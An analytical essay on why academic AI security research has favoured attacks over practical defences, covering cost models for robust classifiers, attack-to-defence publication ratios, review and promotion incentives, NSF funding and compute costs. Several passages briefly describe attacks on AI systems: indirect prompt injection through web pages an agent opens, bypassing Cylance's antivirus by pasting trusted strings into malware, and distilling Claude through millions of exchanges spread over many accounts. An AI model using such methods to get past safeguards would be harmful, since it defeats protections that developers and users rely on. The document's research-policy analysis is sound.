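One defence of the academics is that basic research need not address attacks that criminals use today. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand neural networks, and their discovery was important whether or not anyone exploited it. Later work on adversarial examples also had uses outside security. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted pictures come from the same weakness. If so, research on an unlikely attacker can also help a camera cope with grainy images. Goodfellow made a similar case in a footnote to the 2018 critique, which he co-wrote. He argued that work on small changes is useful basic research when it reveals how deep networks function, and that it may help security later.

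This is a good defence of the research but not of the way many researchers presented it. Gilmer and colleagues quoted papers that called small changes a major security concern in real applications. A paper that makes this claim needs to describe an attacker who would plausibly use the method. Carlini's talk suggests a fair standard for other papers. He said he did not care whether a defence was robust, only whether "we learn something new". By that standard, another small improvement on the benchmark may also fail as science.

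A second defence is that a model has the same weakness however attackers find it. Gradients are a quick way to find inputs that fool a model, but repeated guessing may find them too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that attackers may not use gradients. It suggests that they could instead change parts of a file at random, keep the best result and repeat, though this would take more attempts. On this argument, academics modelled the wrong technique, as the spammers' habit of guessing shows, but could still have been right about the danger.

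Raff and colleagues take the opposing view that most organisations should not pay for robust models at all. They compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model with that of a robust one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ, the two models cost the same when:

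*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks on 1 percent of its inputs, the robust version is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust models often lose more than that, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training them takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount of computing.

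The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does the same damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, then by the same equation the robust model can lose almost nine points of accuracy and still be worth using. Raff and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a loan fraudster who moves the money to an uncooperative country. They also had to use their own judgement to estimate how likely each attack was, because nobody has good data on it.

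Raff and colleagues' case studies are more persuasive than their equation. They examined eight attacks often described as real, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. For most of these attacks, ordinary measures such as limiting who can query the model or having people check a random sample of its decisions would have reduced the risk enough. One exception was an attack on Cylance's antivirus program. Anyone could buy the program, work out which strings of text it trusted, and paste them into malware. They concluded that robust models are most useful when attackers can take the software apart at home or have already stolen the model or its data.

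Academics and practitioners could therefore both be right about their own concerns. A company that can protect its model with other checks has little use for a mathematically robust one, but studying those checks reveals little about what models can and cannot do, which is what some researchers want to know. The criticism of academic work is strongest where a paper claimed to protect a particular kind of system, such as a malware detector, but never considered how people attack it.

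### What language models and agents changed

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. Chatbots and agents are easier for attackers to access. Anyone can open an account and send queries. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so attackers can download them and compute gradients in private. Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the model, because the agent itself opens the attacker's web page.

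The bounded problem describes these attacks poorly because the attacker can write any text and has no original picture to preserve, so there is no natural *ε*. The assumption that outsiders can reach the model overstated attackers' access at many companies in 2023, but it is realistic for a public chatbot. Grosse and colleagues did not measure this shift because they excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

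Attackers have also become easier to find. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues could not point to one incident caused by an adversarial example. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for prompt injection, which academics were also studying. Part of the gap between research and practice closed because the technology changed, not because academics took the critics' advice. Companies began to sell systems that follow instructions written in ordinary language, so people who knew nothing about gradients could attack them.

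Sceptics of model theft underestimated the attackers. Raff and colleagues thought it unrealistic that anyone would copy a model from its answers, because building their own would be easier and the copy would never be better than the original. The following year, Anthropic reported that attackers had used over 16 million exchanges to distill Claude, whereas only 10 of the 40 theft papers in the query comparison needed 100,000 queries or more. The attackers averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, so a generous limit on each account would not have stopped them.

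For older kinds of detector, little seems to have changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks on models that detect network intruders as a powerful research tool but not a practical threat. Outsiders cannot see or query the model, and the features it measures depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one separately, as they could with the pixels in an image. However, the paper's evidence about real attackers comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) also found that most attack research concerned evasion while practitioners worried more about poisoning and theft, but it is a literature review that draws on the same earlier work.

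Some researchers now test systems in commercial use, as in the 2025 malware study, but Silva's classification suggests they are still a small minority in the wider field of AI safety. A paper on prompt injection can therefore address an attack that criminals are pursuing but test it only on a simplified agent that the researchers built themselves.

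## How publication and promotion shape the choice of problem

Academics may neglect practical security work because their careers reward something else. The argument has four steps:

1. An academic career depends on papers at selective conferences.
2. Reviewers at those conferences reward novelty.
3. Work that protects real systems yields fewer papers, or riskier ones.
4. Academics therefore avoid that work.

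Good evidence supports the claims about careers and novelty. It is harder to show that protective work yields fewer papers, and harder still to show that academics avoid it for that reason.

### The arithmetic of a slow project

Some invented numbers show how strong the pull could be. Suppose that an attack project takes six months and has a 40 percent chance of acceptance, while a defence project takes a year and has a 25 percent chance. If *p* is the chance of acceptance and *T* the length of a project in years, a researcher who does one project after another can expect *p*/*T* papers a year:

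attack: 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8 papers a year

defence: 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 papers a year

A defence paper would have to be worth more than three attack papers to make up the difference. Working on defences is also riskier. A doctoral student with three years for research could attempt six attacks or three defences. On these numbers, the chance of having no paper accepted is 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, for the attacks and 0.75³, or about 42 percent, for the defences.

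Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference, which narrows the gap a little. If they can submit each paper up to three times, with the same chance of acceptance each time, and resubmitting takes no extra time, expected output rises to 1.57 attack papers or 0.58 defence papers a year. A professor with a large group can also let one student spend years on a defence while the others publish faster, though that student still bears most of the risk.

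Branches of computing differ widely in how quickly they produce papers. According to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), students in some areas publish two or three papers during a whole doctorate, while students in others publish several a year. In the document, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American university departments, laboratories and companies, asks universities to consider these differences when they compare candidates. Committees that did so would reduce the penalty for slow work.

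### What security reviewers look for

The best evidence on what reviewers value comes from *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with 21 people who had reviewed for the leading security conferences. When asked how they evaluated a paper, nineteen mentioned novelty, but only nine mentioned correctness and three mentioned practicality.

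The reviewers were answering an open question, so one who did not mention practicality may still care about it. When asked what gets a paper rejected, they gave 52 reasons, including "lacking real world applicability". They also had different ideas of novelty, such as a new problem, a new solution or a surprising insight. A defence can be novel in any of these ways, but work that applies a known protection to a system that needs it is at a disadvantage.

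Work that falls between research communities may also be harder to publish. Two of the reviewers told Soneji and colleagues that any paper they received from outside their own field almost certainly did not suit the conference. Reviewers often reject such papers and suggest another venue.

Luck also affects which papers are accepted. Reviewers tended to agree about very good and very bad papers, but several described decisions on the rest as close to random. Some authors exploit this by resubmitting a rejected paper almost unchanged until a committee accepts it. One reviewer defended authors whose jobs depend on publishing, asking "why would you blame them for doing something that works". Random decisions are hardest on people with few papers to submit, which gives students another reason to prefer short projects.

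Reviewers, at least in machine learning, reward other qualities besides novelty. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed over 28,000 submissions to ICLR and found that clear writing, balanced visuals and early submission also correlated with acceptance. These qualities may not themselves cause acceptance, since well-organised teams may do everything better. None of the three obviously favours research on attacks over research on defences.

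### Attack papers and defence papers

If defences are harder to publish, published research should lean towards attacks, and Zhang's count of cited papers suggests that it does. The count covers 16 reviews of the kind security researchers call "systematization of knowledge" (SoK). These cite 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) at security venues and 1.12 to 1 (332 to 297) at AI venues.

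All four leading security conferences published more papers on attacks than on defences, with ratios ranging from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published slightly more on defences. The imbalance was greatest at computer-vision conferences, where much of the work on adversarial examples appeared, with ECCV publishing 17 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, the average ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15 to 1.

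Zhang attributes the imbalance to six differences between the two kinds of work. One is novelty, since every new model is a new target and a single new way to make it fail may be enough for a paper. After the GPT models came out, for example, researchers published a surge of membership inference attacks, which are attempts to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

Reviewers demand more of a defence than of an attack. An attack has to succeed only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to beat it, without making the model slower or less accurate. For example, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model learns from one example at a time, which is rare in practice, but a defence that worked only in that setting would not impress reviewers.

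Attacks are easier to publish than defences because they make a clear story in which people trusted a system and it failed, whereas the next attack paper may overturn a defence paper's claim. A defence may also weaken other protections, for instance by making a model harder to fool but easier to extract private data from. Zhang adds that an arms race affects the two sides' reputations differently, because researchers treat a new attack as a discovery about how models work, even after someone has fixed the flaw, but treat a defence as a temporary repair.

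Attacks can also cost less to develop than defences. Researchers can copy a neural network in a laboratory by using fairly accessible equipment to measure physical signals from the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Companies also seldom publish their defences, so the public record may contain fewer than they use.

### How robust the ratio is

The overall ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Zhang's table lists the attack and defence papers that each review cites, which makes it possible to recalculate the total without any one of them:

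| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 reviews, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The last three rows also include duplicates. The review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. The review of certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Both extremes mainly reflect the reviewers' choice of topic, since a review of attacks naturally cites attack papers.

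The typical review is a better guide. Twelve of the 16 in Zhang's table cite more attack papers than defence papers (Zhang's text gives 11), and the median ratio is 1.8 to 1. The median for the 15 surveys is also 1.8. So the lean towards attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The contrast between security and AI venues may be weaker than it appears, because the 162 papers on certified robustness all come from one review, and many of them were probably published at AI conferences.

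The ratio also cannot show that reviewers are biased, because it includes no rejected papers. If researchers submitted twice as many attack papers as defence papers and reviewers treated both alike, the published ratio would still be two to one.

A shortage of defence papers doesn't show that academics avoid defences, because defences may be harder to publish. If they take longer and fail more often, a defence paper represents much more work than an attack paper. On the invented numbers above, researchers who published 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper would have spent about 72 percent of their time on defence.

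Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2024), in *Who Shares What?*, classified 4,089 abstracts presented at the same four security conferences from 2014 to 2022 and found that all four accepted more defensive work than offensive work. They used a language model to sort the abstracts, and it agreed with human labels on 92 percent of the 264 they checked. If Zhang's ratio for security venues is right, reviewers accept relatively few defences for AI, though they accept plenty for ordinary software. One possible reason is that good defences for AI are scarce. Many early defences against adversarial examples proved weaker than first reported, so reviewers had reason to be suspicious.

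Protecting a system also takes a lot of work that would never become a defence paper. Walter and colleagues compared the defensive abstracts with a US government framework that covers everything from identifying risks to recovering from an attack. The abstracts were least similar to the maintenance category, and academic conferences covered staff training and how organisations make security decisions less than industry ones did. The matching was rough, since two automated methods agreed on only 81 percent of abstracts on average. Still, it suggests that academics study protective technology far more than its upkeep.

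### Two replies to Zhang

Zhang discusses two alternative views. The first is that the present balance is right, because researchers must understand how AI systems fail before they can protect them, and premature defences could give false confidence. Attack research can also correct exaggerated fears. For example, one review found that some attacks on private training data were weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

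Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for adversarial examples, membership inference or model theft, which researchers have studied for years. Zhang argues that if the imbalance were a feature of young fields, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap is the difference between two paper counts, which can widen in a growing field even when their ratio stays the same.

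Zhang wants more public research because defences that exist only inside companies give other researchers nothing to test or build on. The opposing view is that there are already enough defence papers and too few usable defences. A method may work in a paper but slow a product down, cost too much or require new hardware, and another paper would not solve these problems. Zhang concedes that this may be true in some areas and broadens the proposal to include engineering, deployment and maintenance as well as research.

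This second view fits the earlier evidence on adversarial examples, where academics published dozens of defences that few companies needed. It also makes the career problem worse, because if the most useful work is engineering, academics need credit for something other than papers.

### What hiring and promotion committees count

Promotion policies around the world put research first. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, studied 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. They estimated how often a typical researcher would face each criterion:

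| Criterion | Share of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
| Patents | 63% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Societal impact | 53% |
| Commercial work and consultancy | 37% |
| Interdisciplinarity | 20% |

These policies cover every discipline, and the mention of a criterion does not show how much weight a committee gives it. But in many places an academic who protects a widely used system could at least argue for credit under societal impact. Lim and colleagues did not track software or vulnerability reports as separate criteria.

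For computing in North America, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest advice in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, also written for the CRA. They tell committees to judge the quality and impact of a candidate's work rather than count papers. They acknowledge that people often count papers anyway, because nobody has time to read them all, and suspect that this encourages incremental work and even fraud. The CRA had published much the same advice in 2015, when Friedman and Schneider, in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, asked committees to concentrate on a few strong publications or artifacts. The repetition suggests that many committees had not followed it.

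Software gets credit in principle, but *Ten Simple Rules for Recognizing Data and Software Contributions* describes such work as "almost systematically trumped" by journal publications. Amato and colleagues suggest looking at downloads and numbers of users, but warn that a popular program may involve no significant intellectual contribution. Someone who spends years maintaining a tool that others use to test their models could be denied credit for that reason. Even universities with a policy on software often give no details about how to apply it, according to *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software* (2025).

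Vulnerability reports are harder to get credit for. The CRA's guidance does not mention them, although finding a flaw and getting a company to fix it may protect more people than a paper does. A candidate for promotion can cite the fix as evidence of impact, but the surest way to get credit is to publish a paper about the flaw, and the work must be new enough for reviewers to accept it.

Amato and colleagues call advising governments and working on technical standards important, but they class both as service, the third part of an academic's job after research and teaching. *Ten Simple Rules for Recognizing Data and Software Contributions* identifies this division between scholarship and service as the core of the problem in getting software recognized, and it could affect policy work too. A professor who helps a standards agency define prompt injection may do useful work that a promotion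 committee does not count as research.

Universities also often require national or international prominence in one discipline, and Amato and colleagues note that interdisciplinary researchers, who divide their time among several, may not achieve it in any. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the young field of computer science and law, advises department heads on making the case for tenure because such cases "are often harder to make in new fields". It suggests asking senior people in either discipline for letters.

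The statistical evidence for a career penalty on interdisciplinary research is weaker in computing than elsewhere. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and became professors at US universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 for how far it ranged across disciplines. In four broad fields, an extra 0.1 on this scale reduced the odds of a post at a top 5 percent university by between 10.5 and 13.1 percent. Mathematics and computing were largely an exception, though graduates of the top universities faced a penalty there too.

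That result is only partly reassuring for AI security. Zheng and colleagues studied only people who got a tenure-track job, which leaves out anyone the system had already excluded. A thesis that combined machine learning with computer security might also score low on their scale, because both subjects belong to computing. Work that mixed computing with law or politics would be more likely to score high.

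Some universities now look specifically for AI security researchers. The University of Georgia has advertised a tenure-track post emphasizing AI security. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Open Faculty Positions in the Computer Science and Engineering Department* invited applications for posts starting in autumn 2026 and listed security problems caused by generative AI as a particular interest. Two advertisements do not establish a trend, but they show that working on AI security does not rule out a candidate everywhere. They do not specify whether the people hired will earn tenure by protecting systems or by publishing attacks.

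### The case that academia suits the work

Saurabh Bagchi, a professor at Purdue University, thinks academics have good reasons to work on AI security. In the first part of his two-part essay *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, published on BLOG@CACM in 2025, he describes the advantages of companies, which have more computing power and data and pay better. In the second part, he argues that academics can adapt freely available models such as Meta's Llama for a fraction of the cost of training one, and that universities get a steady supply of talented students.

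He mainly argues that academics are free to publish the flaws they find. Companies often forbid their staff, openly or tacitly, to look for holes in products that make money. He writes in the second part of the BLOG@CACM essay that academics "make a name by finding vulnerabilities". He mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Carlini, who left Google DeepMind in March 2025.

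This is one professor's opinion, and two famous departures do not show how often companies silence their researchers. Academics' freedom is also limited when a company controls access to its model or a result is too dangerous to publish. But the four-step argument omits Bagchi's point that the pressure to publish can draw academics towards security as well as away from it. It draws them mainly to finding flaws. Bagchi says that academics then suggest remedies, but almost always need a company's help to put them into a real product.

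Timing is another reason to doubt that career rewards explain everything. Universities valued conference papers in 2019 and still do, yet the share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has risen steeply since then. A constant incentive cannot by itself explain both the slow start and the rapid growth, though it could help explain the growth once something else had changed. After ChatGPT made language models popular, finding a new attack on a language model became a quick way to produce a novel paper about a widely used system.

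### What conferences have tried

Conference organisers can change some of these rewards without waiting for universities, for example by creating a new venue. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) announced SaTML, a conference to study weaknesses in machine-learning systems and help build "a unified, coherent scientific community". It first met in North Carolina in February 2023. Its fourth meeting was in Munich in March 2026, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*.

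SaTML's reviewers know both machine learning and security, so a paper that combines them is less likely to seem out of place. The call for its first meeting, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asked for work on attacks, defences, forensic analysis and the safe integration of models into larger systems. By 2026, the topics listed in *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* also included "secure and safe machine learning in practice". But a young conference helps a career only if hiring committees respect it. According to the paper on computer science and law, many tenure candidates can be expected to have published in an established computing or law venue as well as at the field's own symposium.

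An established conference can also narrow its scope. USENIX told authors that AI papers submitted to its 2026 security conference must be relevant to the wider systems security community or risk rejection without review. The rule should discourage attacks on toy models with no connection to a real system, but it might also turn away basic work on why models are vulnerable.

SaTML's first call also invited systematizations and position papers. A position paper argues for a view and need not present a new method. Academics can use one to criticise their own field, as Zhang did. Systematizations can do the same. Two of the reviews in Zhang's count, both from SaTML, criticised how other researchers had evaluated their attacks. Position papers also propose changes to the reviewing system. *Position: The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) suggests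 digital badges that the top 10 and top 30 percent of reviewers could display on their academic profiles. The badges might improve the quality of reviews, but they would not make reviewers value protective work more.

Artifact evaluation is a larger reform, in which volunteers check that a paper's artifacts (the code, data or other material behind it) exist and work. Papers with good artifacts may earn badges. In principle, this gives researchers credit for building software that others, including defenders, can use.

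*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from a decade of the four leading security conferences. Only 40 percent of the papers had artifacts, and introducing artifact evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to whether artifacts were available or worked. Evaluation was usually optional and came after acceptance, so authors could ignore it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, cites evidence that conference policies can change how researchers share their work, particularly by moving artifacts to stable hosting services.

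Some conferences have since made sharing compulsory. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required authors to make artifacts available during review or explain why they could not. According to its call for artifacts, USENIX would reject even a provisionally accepted paper if the authors withheld them without a satisfactory reason. Checking that an artifact works remained optional, according to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" sharing for its 2027 meeting.

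Sharing rules could discourage practical research. Computer systems researchers on one panel worried that students would avoid work that could not earn all the badges (*HotOS XIX Panel Report*, 2023). A study of a company's own spam filter, based on confidential data, might be one such project. USENIX accepts confidentiality agreements and unpatched flaws as possible reasons to withhold material, but authors must still persuade the organisers.

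The same conference limited each author to seven papers per submission round in 2026, and USENIX has kept the cap for 2027. The cap is too high to affect most researchers' choice of problem. The 2026 rules also abolished major revisions, which had let authors improve a promising paper and return it to the same reviewers. Several reviewers whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed had liked major revisions because they encouraged constructive advice. Abolishing them may hurt defence papers most, since reviewers can nearly always think of one more attack that the authors should have tested.

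Credit for disclosure is less formal. Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, and some now present the company's response as one of their results. According to a paper on electric-vehicle charging in the programme for WOOT '26, a USENIX conference on attack research, several manufacturers issued updates or added safeguards after the researchers contacted them. Reviewers can treat such fixes as evidence that an attack mattered. But researchers still get this credit through an attack paper, so someone who finds a well-known type of flaw and quietly gets it fixed has little to submit.

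## Research money, staff and computing power

University groups need grants, staff and computing power to study AI security, and companies can outspend them on all three. These shortages affect every branch of AI research, so they cannot on their own explain why security made up such a small share of it, although they are a popular explanation for why universities were slow.

### Who pays, and on what terms

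The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major source of US government money for university computer science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards through its main security programme, according to *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million for up to four years. Academics propose their own topics within five broad areas, one of which is cybersecurity and AI, so AI security gets only part of the money.

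NSF prefers proposals that reveal principles useful across many kinds of system over "ad-hoc solutions that are not generalizable". It has dropped a category for moving research into practice and now directs such proposals to other programmes. People whose main job is at a for-profit company cannot be senior members of a project. These terms suit a professor with a new theory of prompt injection better than one who wants to spend three years protecting a hospital's chatbot.

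Defence agencies more often choose the problem themselves and hire teams to solve it. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced GARD, a programme to develop defences against attempts to deceive machine-learning systems. Both universities and companies took part. More research money may now come from the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* notes that the president's 2026 budget request signalled a shift in funding from civilian agencies to defence, and that Congress largely agreed to the defence part. Academics can benefit if they can accept the limits some defence contracts place on publication.

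Companies support university research through gifts, which usually have few conditions, and through contracts, which may let the company read a paper before it is published. Foundations have offered larger sums. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. That is two-thirds of the annual budget of NSF's security programme, but only some of the topics involved attackers, and the call was not limited to universities. The newsletter *AI 161 Part 2* complained that the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, listed AI model safety last among its priorities, after health, jobs, children and biosecurity, though the order doesn't show how the foundation will divide its money. Britain's AI Security Institute also gives grants to academics.

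### NSF's budget in 2025 and 2026

Congress has largely protected NSF's budget, yet the number of new grants has fallen by almost half in two years:

| Fiscal year (from October) | White House request | Congress provided | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.4 billion | $9.1 billion | 11,000 |
| 2025 | $10.2 billion | $8.8 billion | 8,800 |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | about 6,100 |

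The budget figures come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), and the grant numbers for 2024 and 2025 come from Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*, a summary of reporting by *Science*. The 2026 estimate comes from Wen Lele's *US NSF Issues Fewest New Grants in 40 Years* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an article in *Nature*. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was still more than a billion dollars behind on its grants with nine days left in the fiscal year.

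Wen attributes the drop in 2026 mainly to two NSF decisions. NSF put $1 billion into a central account that its core programmes could not use, and intended most of it for a new scheme in fields such as AI and advanced materials. It also began paying most grants in full upfront instead of year by year.

Paying grants in full at the start does the most damage during the changeover. A hypothetical programme with $60 million a year might award grants of $800,000 spread over four years. If it pays $200,000 a year for each grant, it can support 300 grants at once and start 75 new ones annually. When it switches to paying new grants in full, it still owes instalments on 225 old ones, which cost $45 million that year. The remaining $15 million pays for only 18 new grants. As the old grants end, the number of new ones rises to 37 the next year and 56 the year after, then returns to 75. A professor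 with six years to earn tenure could spend three of them waiting for the number to recover.

NSF has also cancelled existing grants. Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks US research cuts, gives figures in *NSF Summary* that add up to 1,043 terminated grants worth $616 million. The computing directorate lost 85 of them, worth $45 million, while STEM education lost 417. The true number of disrupted projects is probably higher. In *New NSF terminations* (2026), Grant Witness says that NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, and that public records omit suspensions such as those at UC Berkeley.

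The security programme remains open to research proposals, though NSF has stopped accepting education proposals under it. The White House has again asked for deep cuts in 2027, which would reduce the computing directorate's budget by 63 percent, from $933 million to $346 million. Under that request, NSF estimates that it would fund 7 percent of research proposals across the agency, compared with 18 percent in its 2025 plan.

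The security programme lets each academic take part in only two research proposals a year. If its success rate were 18 percent, an academic who submitted two every year would win a grant every 2.8 years on average. At 7 percent, the average wait would be about seven years, longer than the usual trial period before tenure. Academics can also apply elsewhere, and Congress rejected a similar request for 2026. Even so, the prospect of such a cut may discourage a supervisor from taking on a new student.

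### Why companies may spend too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. A published method for detecting hidden instructions in web pages fits this description. Suppose that it costs $5 million to develop and saves each of ten AI companies $2 million. Together they would gain $20 million, but any company that paid alone would lose $3 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. If *c* is the cost of the research and *b*ᵢ the benefit to company *i*:

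company *i* gains by paying alone if *b*ᵢ > *c*

the companies gain as a group if *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *c*

Public money can pay for research that the market would not when the second condition holds but nobody meets the first. The case for public funding is even stronger if benefits to outsiders count. For example, a hacker may use a chatbot to rob a business that has never bought one, and the chatbot's developer may bear none of the loss.

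Profit can also discourage AI companies from studying or publicising problems that might hurt sales or attract regulators, according to Strauss and colleagues. They complain that companies' occasional disclosures about risk are almost entirely about malicious use and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. Companies may have less reason to stay silent about misuse than about other kinds of harm, because a company looks vigilant when it reports criminals among its users but culpable when it reports its product's addictive features.

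The public-good argument has limits. One large company may save enough money from the research to pay for it alone, or several may share the cost. A company may also develop a defence, keep it secret and sell a safer product, which leaves nobody else able to build on the work. If the research is dual-use, criminals can also use published results. Publication then needs care, but a government can still pay for the research and share it only with defenders.

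By this argument, NSF is right to favour general principles, because a single company would struggle to profit from them. But the argument applies equally to maintaining free security tools that many companies use. NSF has separate programmes for open-source software and for moving research into practice, with $43 million and $30 million respectively in its 2025 plan. The 2027 request would cut both by about half.

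### Departures to industry

Universities were losing AI researchers long before ChatGPT was released. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023) that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

The pay gap has since become extreme for top researchers. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. NSF's entire security programme would spend $240 million in that time.

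Schneier and Sanders also describe a 2025 study by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, who built a model from data on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. These groups differ in both experience and reputation, and the comparison doesn't mean that most top young researchers leave. For example, if one in 2,000 of the more experienced group moved each year, a rate 100 times higher would be one in 20. Even that would be a serious loss, because the younger researchers may have decades of supervising students ahead of them.

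Besides money, AI companies offer researchers the use of models months ahead of those available to the public. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) cites figures according to which the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. An academic who stays at a university may therefore fall behind in knowledge and speed. Chandar and Frazier write that colleagues at their universities, Stanford and Texas, have left for what they call the "Silicon Tower". Both authors chose to stay, and they worry that society will lose the independent expertise it needs to govern AI.

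Universities can offer researchers the freedom to publish, which partly makes up for lower pay. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. A discount of that size would not close the gap with a company that pays twice as much. Schneier and Sanders advise universities to raise the pay of students and junior researchers, and to reward academics for public work such as maintaining open-source software, rather than try to match the highest offers.

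Researchers who leave universities may keep working on security. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes work on making models safe and secure as moving to AI companies and to non-profits that have more resources than universities and act faster. Departures can slow university research even while the field as a whole grows. The loss to the public depends on whether the researchers' new employers let them publish.

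### What a university can afford to run

Some security research needs enormous computing power, and some needs very little. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic involved in training a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which it learns. Suppose that a graphics processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent. The rule then gives these rough costs:

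| Task | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model with 8 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens | 20 minutes | under $1 |
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 83 hours | $210 |
| Train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 hours | $1.25 million |
| Train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million hours | $10.9 million |

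These figures leave out failed runs, data and staff, so they understate the real cost. Even so, training one 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost slightly more than the largest research grant in NSF's security programme, while adapting a model that a company has already released costs almost nothing.

Researchers can study many attacks on language models with only a released model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a student can load it onto one good graphics processor and compute gradients. Studying poisoning costs more because it requires training models on tampered data, but 50 training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model would cost about $10,400. The results may not hold, however, for a model a thousand times larger.

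Research on agents can be expensive even when no models are trained. Testing five models on 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each task, takes 50,000 runs. At an assumed 50 cents a run, the test costs $25,000, and the team must pay to repeat it whenever it changes the defence. The average NSF research grant in the 2025 plan was $192,400 a year, so one test would use about an eighth of a year's funding, most of which is normally spent on people.

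The most capable models are the hardest for a university to study alone. To find out whether a frontier model can help an amateur break into a well-protected network, researchers have to test that model, because a smaller one may lack the skill. They need the developer's permission to run tests that look like crimes, though they don't need to train the model themselves. To study distillation attacks as they happen, they would need records of customers' traffic, which more computing power can't replace.

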